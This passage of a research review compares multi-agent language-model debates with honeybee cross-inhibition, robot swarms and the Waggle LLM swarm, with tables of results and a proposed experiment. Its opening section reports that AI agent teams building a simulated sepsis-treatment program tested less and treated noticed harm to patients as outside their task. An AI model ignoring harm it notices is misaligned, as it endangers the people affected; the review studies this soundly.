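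Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 had sepsis, no program could treat every case and stay within budget. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent's program, and 36 points lower for teams of Claude Opus 4.7.

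Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. Other changes worked better, averaged over five models:

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (may be chance) | 74% |
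| Written safety requirements | 15 points | 6% |
| A safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Requirements and a safety lead | 32 points | 62% |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Agents in ordinary teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed patients being harmed, they often treated it as outside their task. This diffusion of responsibility resembles premature convergence because the team finishes before anyone has weighed evidence it could easily have collected.

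A higher score means a more cautious choice between two conflicting goals, not a more accurate answer. For example, a program that treated everyone would catch every case. The results also varied by task. On the news recommender task, Mythos Preview teams were only 3 points less safe than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. A lead with poor judgement could also impose a mistake on the whole team, but these experiments did not test that.

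### Costs and comparisons with voting

| Intervention | Failure it mainly targets | Added cost | Comparison with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreeable agents | Premature convergence | Testing many combinations | None; Yao and colleagues used a single agent |
| ConsensAgent | Both | Training a rewriter, and usually more rounds | GPT-4o revision and vote, without matching computation |
| Diverse start | Premature convergence | Ten first answers instead of five | 5 votes against 30 responses |
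| Trained confidence | Premature convergence | Training on questions with known answers | 5 untrained voters against 25 responses |
| Penalties for flips and disagreement | Oscillation and deadlock | Training on questions with known answers | None; Tang and colleagues used other debates |
| Hidden labels | Premature convergence, perhaps oscillation | Almost none | Main comparison is with labelled debate |
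| Devil's advocate | Premature convergence | One agent's effort, and possibly more rounds | None; Qian did not measure accuracy |
| Safety lead | Problems that nobody acts on | Part of one agent's time | None; Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent |

Zhu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison with voting, but their debates used five or six times as many responses as the vote. Hiding labels takes so little extra computation that it only has to improve on ordinary debate to be worth using. ConsensAgent and trained confidence have to outperform a vote that uses the same amount of computation, with the same rewritten questions for ConsensAgent and the same trained agents for trained confidence.

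## Cross-inhibition in robot swarms and language-model swarms

A honeybee's stop signal makes a supporter of an option drop it without taking up another. Hidden labels, devil's advocates and safety leads do not have this effect. Engineers have copied the rule in robot swarms, where they can program every member, and a recent swarm of language models uses a related idea.

### Copying a speaker or losing an opinion

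Researchers often compare cross-inhibition with the voter model, a simple rule for how opinions spread. In both, two agents meet at random, and one speaks while the other listens. In the voter model, the listener copies the speaker's option, as in direct switching in the honeybee models. Under cross-inhibition, a listener that supports a different option becomes uncommitted, and a listener that is already uncommitted adopts the speaker's option. An uncommitted speaker does not change the listener's state.

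Suppose agent 1 supports A and agent 2 supports B (U stands for uncommitted):

| Meeting | Speaker | Voter model | Cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A, B | A, B |
| 1 | Agent 1 | A, A | A, U |
| 2 | Agent 2 | A, A | A, U |
| 3 | Agent 1 | A, A | A, A |

With two agents, the first speaker wins under either rule, but cross-inhibition takes longer. In larger groups, the rules give different results. If 60 of 100 voter-model agents support A and 40 support B, a supporter of A converts a supporter of B in about 24% of meetings, and the reverse happens equally often, so A's lead stays the same on average. If 50 agents under cross-inhibition support A, 30 support B and 20 are uncommitted, each side loses an average of about 0.15 supporters per meeting through conflict. A gains 0.10 by recruiting uncommitted agents and B gains only 0.06, so A's lead widens.

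In a group of five without outside influences, both rules eventually produce agreement, but they give the initial minority different chances:

| Initial supporters of A | A wins, voter model | A wins, cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 31% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 6% |

These figures assume that agents react only to which option a speaker supports, not to the speaker's arguments. Under that assumption, cross-inhibition favours the initial majority whether it is right or wrong.

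### Swarms with stubborn members

In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) tested both rules on 100 Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating and exchange infrared messages over about 10 cm. Each swarm started evenly split between two equally good options and included some stubborn robots, half for each option, that broadcast their opinion but never listened.

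| Rule | Stubborn robots | Result over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 20 | No decision |
| Voter model | 4 | Mostly undecided, with brief majorities |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | A quick decision that lasted |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | Large majorities, but the swarm changed sides more than once |

The results appear to come from one run per row, but they fit the mathematics well. In the voter model, stubborn agents shrink any lead because the larger side has more members for them to convert. Under cross-inhibition, a lead grows if the uncommitted robots outnumber each side's stubborn robots. At an even split, the robots that aren't stubborn divide equally between A, B and uncommitted. With 20 stubborn robots, ten on each side, about 27 robots are uncommitted, so a small lead grows. With 40 stubborn robots, 20 on each side, only 20 are uncommitted, and the lead stops growing. Reina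 and colleagues find the same 40% limit.

In small groups, chance alone can produce a majority. In the voter model without stubborn agents, groups of fewer than about 200 usually have a majority, though not a stable one, if each agent spontaneously changes its mind at a rate of 0.005. A debate among five agents may therefore not need cross-inhibition to reach agreement.

When options differ in quality, robots can advertise better ones more often. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe this weighted voter model in three steps:

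1. An agent estimates the quality of its current option.
2. It broadcasts that option at a frequency proportional to the estimate.
3. It switches to the first option it hears from a neighbour.

If four neighbours support an option of quality 0.5 and four support one of quality 1, the agent picks the better option two thirds of the time. Soma and colleagues prove that a large population following this rule learns like a single program learning by trial and error. An option gains support in proportion to how far its quality exceeds the current average, so if two options are equally good, neither gains.

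The weighted voter model is better than cross-inhibition at correcting mistakes. When Reina and colleagues started simulated swarms in agreement on the worse option, the weighted voter model quickly reversed the decision. Cross-inhibition often left the swarm stuck on the worse option, especially when the options were close in quality. Adding stubborn agents on both sides could free the swarm, because the better option then always had a few supporters.

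### Swarms that keep checking the options

*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) turned the honeybee equations into instructions for individual agents. An agent's chance of taking an action in one time step is that action's rate in the equations multiplied by the length of the step. An agent that discovers a site at a rate of 0.6 per second and updates every 0.2 seconds has a 12% chance of discovering it at each update.

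In the first of their simulations, agents discovered a site of quality *v* at a rate of 0.6*v* and recruited others to it at 0.1*v*. They never abandoned a site spontaneously. Agreement on a worse site B can last under these rules only if

discovery rate of A < discovery rate of B + recruitment rate to B

If A has quality 1 and B has 0.8, the two sides are 0.60 and 0.56, so agreement on B breaks down. If B has quality 0.9, the sides are 0.60 and 0.63, and the group can get stuck. Discovery was deliberately made six times as strong as recruitment, so that agents relied mainly on their own searches. Among runs that finished in time, groups chose correctly at least 90% of the time when the sites differed by more than 15%, except for groups of ten, which were more affected by chance.

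Agents that keep checking their surroundings for themselves can also prevent agreement. *Robot Swarms Break Decision Deadlocks in Collective Perception Through Cross-Inhibition* (Zakir, Dorigo and Reina, 2022) simulated robots that took opinions from one another and from their surroundings. The robots reached consensus through direct switching only when one option was better. Cross-inhibition also let them break ties between equal options, and how long they stayed undecided was a key factor.

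*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 50 physical Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles. Each robot alternated between estimating the quality of its colour and broadcasting its opinion, and it broadcast for longer if the quality seemed high. It then usually updated its opinion from a neighbour, but sometimes from the tile beneath it. In some tests the worse colour covered more of the floor, so the tiles could mislead the swarm.

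Their models and simulations show how often robots can follow the tiles before the swarm loses a clear majority:

| Rule | Largest share of updates from tiles |
|---|---|
| Direct switching, worse option 92% as good | about 5% |
| Direct switching, worse option 82% as good | about 10% |
| Cross-inhibition, but a conflicting tile makes the robot switch at once | about 17% |
| Cross-inhibition, and a conflicting tile makes the robot uncommitted | about 40% |

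The last two rows differ only in whether a robot passes through the uncommitted state after its own observation contradicts it. Comparing them gives good evidence that the state is useful even when no message from a rival triggers it.

The 24 runs with physical robots followed the same trends. Zakir and colleagues released videos of eight conditions, which suggests about three runs per condition, so the runs confirm the general pattern better than the exact limits.

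Swarms using cross-inhibition sometimes chose the worse colour, particularly when the swarm was small. A moderate amount of information from the tiles made them more accurate, because agreement on the worse colour was then no longer stable. Too much information prevented a clear majority, and it took less information to do this with five options than with two.

### Thresholds and group recruitment

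March-Pons and colleagues found that in the model where bees ignore stop signals until many scouts are sending them, both sides can grow before they start to suppress each other. This threshold helps most when agents often discover options by themselves. More discovery makes proportional inhibition slower and the final majority weaker, but it makes threshold inhibition faster and the majority stronger. In a debate between five agents, however, a 30% threshold would require two opponents, so a lone agent with the correct answer could not inhibit anyone.

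A later model by the same team removes inhibition altogether. In *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025), an uncommitted agent is more likely to join an option if two connected neighbours both support it. With only one-to-one recruitment and some independent discovery, the model stays split between two equal options. Group recruitment breaks the tie when

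λ₂ρ² > 4π

Here λ₂ is the strength of group recruitment, ρ is the share of agents that support either option at an even split, and π is the rate of independent discovery. λ₂ and π are both relative to the rate of abandonment. If ρ = 0.8 and π = 0.05, λ₂ must be above about 0.31.

This resembles the more-than-proportional response to majorities in the language-model experiments by Okawa and by De Marzo and colleagues.

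### Waggle, a swarm of language models

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the honeybee stop-signal study as part of the inspiration for its swarm of language-model agents. Each agent is a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on decisions by GPT-4o. Agents have no names, roles or information about the size of the group. Each one receives its own evidence, its current commitment (if it has one), and short records from a few neighbours.

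Each record contains a claim, scores from 0 to 4 for support, conflict and novelty, and a lifetime of up to eight steps. A fixed program checks new records against the sender's evidence. When an agent passes on a neighbour's record, the program prevents the agent from raising the scores and shortens the record's lifetime by at least one step. A repeated claim therefore eventually disappears unless an agent has fresh evidence for it, whereas repetition in an ordinary debate can make a claim more persuasive.

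Suppose an agent has committed to A and new evidence favours B:

1. The agent receives evidence against A, which the program verifies.
2. It challenges A and drops its commitment. It can now continue without supporting any option.
3. The challenge spreads to its neighbours, while old records supporting A expire.
4. Once the agent has enough support for B, it commits to B.

In spatial tasks, "enough" means a support score of at least 8 from two channels, with no conflict. This is a kind of quorum, but each agent applies it to what it has received locally.

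The main language test, SILO-Bench, splits information among agents that must combine it by exchanging messages. The figures are success rates:

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary messages | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |
| Hand-written swarm rule | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Agent Distillation, the best rival at 64 | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
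| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |

Waggle's advantage over the simple methods is modest in groups of fewer than 64 agents. With 64 agents, it still solved only 17.1% of the hardest tasks. In a separate set of 64-agent runs, it scored 68.5%, while the hand-written rule scored 15.4%. Waggle's exact success rate is therefore uncertain, but its lead over the simple methods is large in both sets.

Much of that lead comes from the model learning when to share, challenge or commit. When Zou and colleagues kept the records and the checking program but replaced the trained model, success fell from 68.2% to 39.2% with an untrained Qwen3-4B and to 27.6% with a fixed set of rules.

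### Reopening a decision after new evidence

Zou and colleagues also tested whether Waggle could escape lock-in. They let groups of 32 or 64 agents commit to a decision and then introduced evidence against it. In one task, agents chasing a target found that it had moved. A group recovered if it reopened its commitment in response to the new evidence and then formed a new one that fitted that evidence.

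| Version | Groups that recovered |
|---|---|
| Waggle | 36 of 40 |
| Records never expire | 33 of 40 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23 of 40 |
| Fixed set of rules | 14 of 40 |
| No handling of conflict | 0 of 40 |
| Commitments are permanent | 0 of 40 |

The two zeros are limited evidence. Recovery requires an agent to reopen its commitment, so a version with permanent commitments fails by definition, and removing conflict handling makes success almost impossible. The comparison with the untrained model is stronger evidence because that model had the same opportunity to reopen its commitment. Removing expiry mainly slowed recovery, by about four rounds.

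In one example with 32 agents, challenges peaked one round after the target moved. A round later, more agents supported the new commitment (B) than the old one (A). The group moved from A through an uncommitted state to B, as a swarm with cross-inhibition might.

A stop signal gives a scout bee no new information about her site, and she may stop dancing just because the sender supports another one. Waggle has no stop signal as such, and supporting B is not enough to inhibit a supporter of A. Instead, a conflict record carries evidence against a claim, and an agent reopens its commitment when that evidence passes a check.

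The records did not reliably break ties either. In a task where agents had to elect a leader, the group's score was 0.50 without random priority numbers and 0.80 with them. Nearly all of the gain came from networks in which several agents had equivalent positions. These agents, like the identical agents in Yuan and colleagues' task, needed something to tell them apart.

### From the bee model to a debate

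Each process in the bee model has a rough equivalent in a standard debate:

| Bee process | Equivalent in a debate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Answering alone in round 1 | Scouts can search at any time, while agents usually answer independently only once |
| Recruitment | Adopting a peer's answer | A recruited scout inspects the site before dancing, while an agent may not check the answer |
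| Abandonment | Giving up an answer | A scout can support nothing, while an agent must immediately choose another answer |
| Cross-inhibition | Objecting to a rival answer | Stop signals can silence a dancer, while an agent can repeat its answer in the next round |
| Quorum | Requiring a number of matching answers | Scouts inspect a site themselves, while agents may match because they copied one another |

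A standard debate has no uncommitted state because agents must answer in every round. An agent that loses confidence in A either switches directly to B, as in the voter model, or keeps defending A. The larger side therefore has no undecided agents to recruit.

Letting agents write "I don't know" would only partly solve this, because an agent's old argument for A would remain in the transcript, where other agents could read it. To make the agent uncommitted, the program would have to remove both the agent's answer and argument from the next round. The agent should then be free to choose any answer, including A, and should not count towards a quorum until it has chosen one.

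Unlike the two-agent example, debates also update everyone at once. If a supporter of A and a supporter of B read each other's answers simultaneously, the voter model makes them swap answers. Cross-inhibition makes both uncommitted, so neither has an answer to recruit the other with. The program would have to inhibit one agent at a time or ask uncommitted agents to work on the question again.

Some debates have had uncommitted agents by accident, such as the medical debates in which agents gave no usable answer in round 1. Many of those groups later recovered, but this is weak evidence that abstaining helps, because some of the agents had failed to finish answering rather than chosen to abstain.

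### A direct test in debate

Waggle does not test cross-inhibition between rival answers, and neither do the debate experiments by Du, Choi, Li and their colleagues. A direct test could give the same questions to five groups of the same models:

1. One group holds an ordinary debate.
2. Another may abstain in any round.
3. A third may abstain and also receives targeted stop signals. After each round, the program randomly pairs supporters of two different answers and makes one of them uncommitted.
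4. A fourth receives the same number of stop signals, but the program picks any committed agent at random, so the larger side loses supporters more often.
5. The fifth votes on independent answers, using as many model calls as the debates.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether stop signals add anything to permission to abstain. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether the signals have to target rivals, as they do in the honeybee model. Researchers should count undecided groups separately from groups that agree on a wrong answer, since a method could reduce one while increasing the other. They should also separate questions by whether a majority starts with the correct answer. If agents ignore arguments, cross-inhibition should help a correct majority of three out of five but hurt a correct minority of two.

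The experiment would need to be larger than many debate studies. Each condition would need roughly 450 debates that begin with a 3–2 split to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 69% in how often the majority wins. The experiment could also test for lock-in by introducing a proof of the correct answer after a group has agreed on a wrong one. Strong stop signals could make lock-in worse, as they did in Bidari and colleagues' foraging model.
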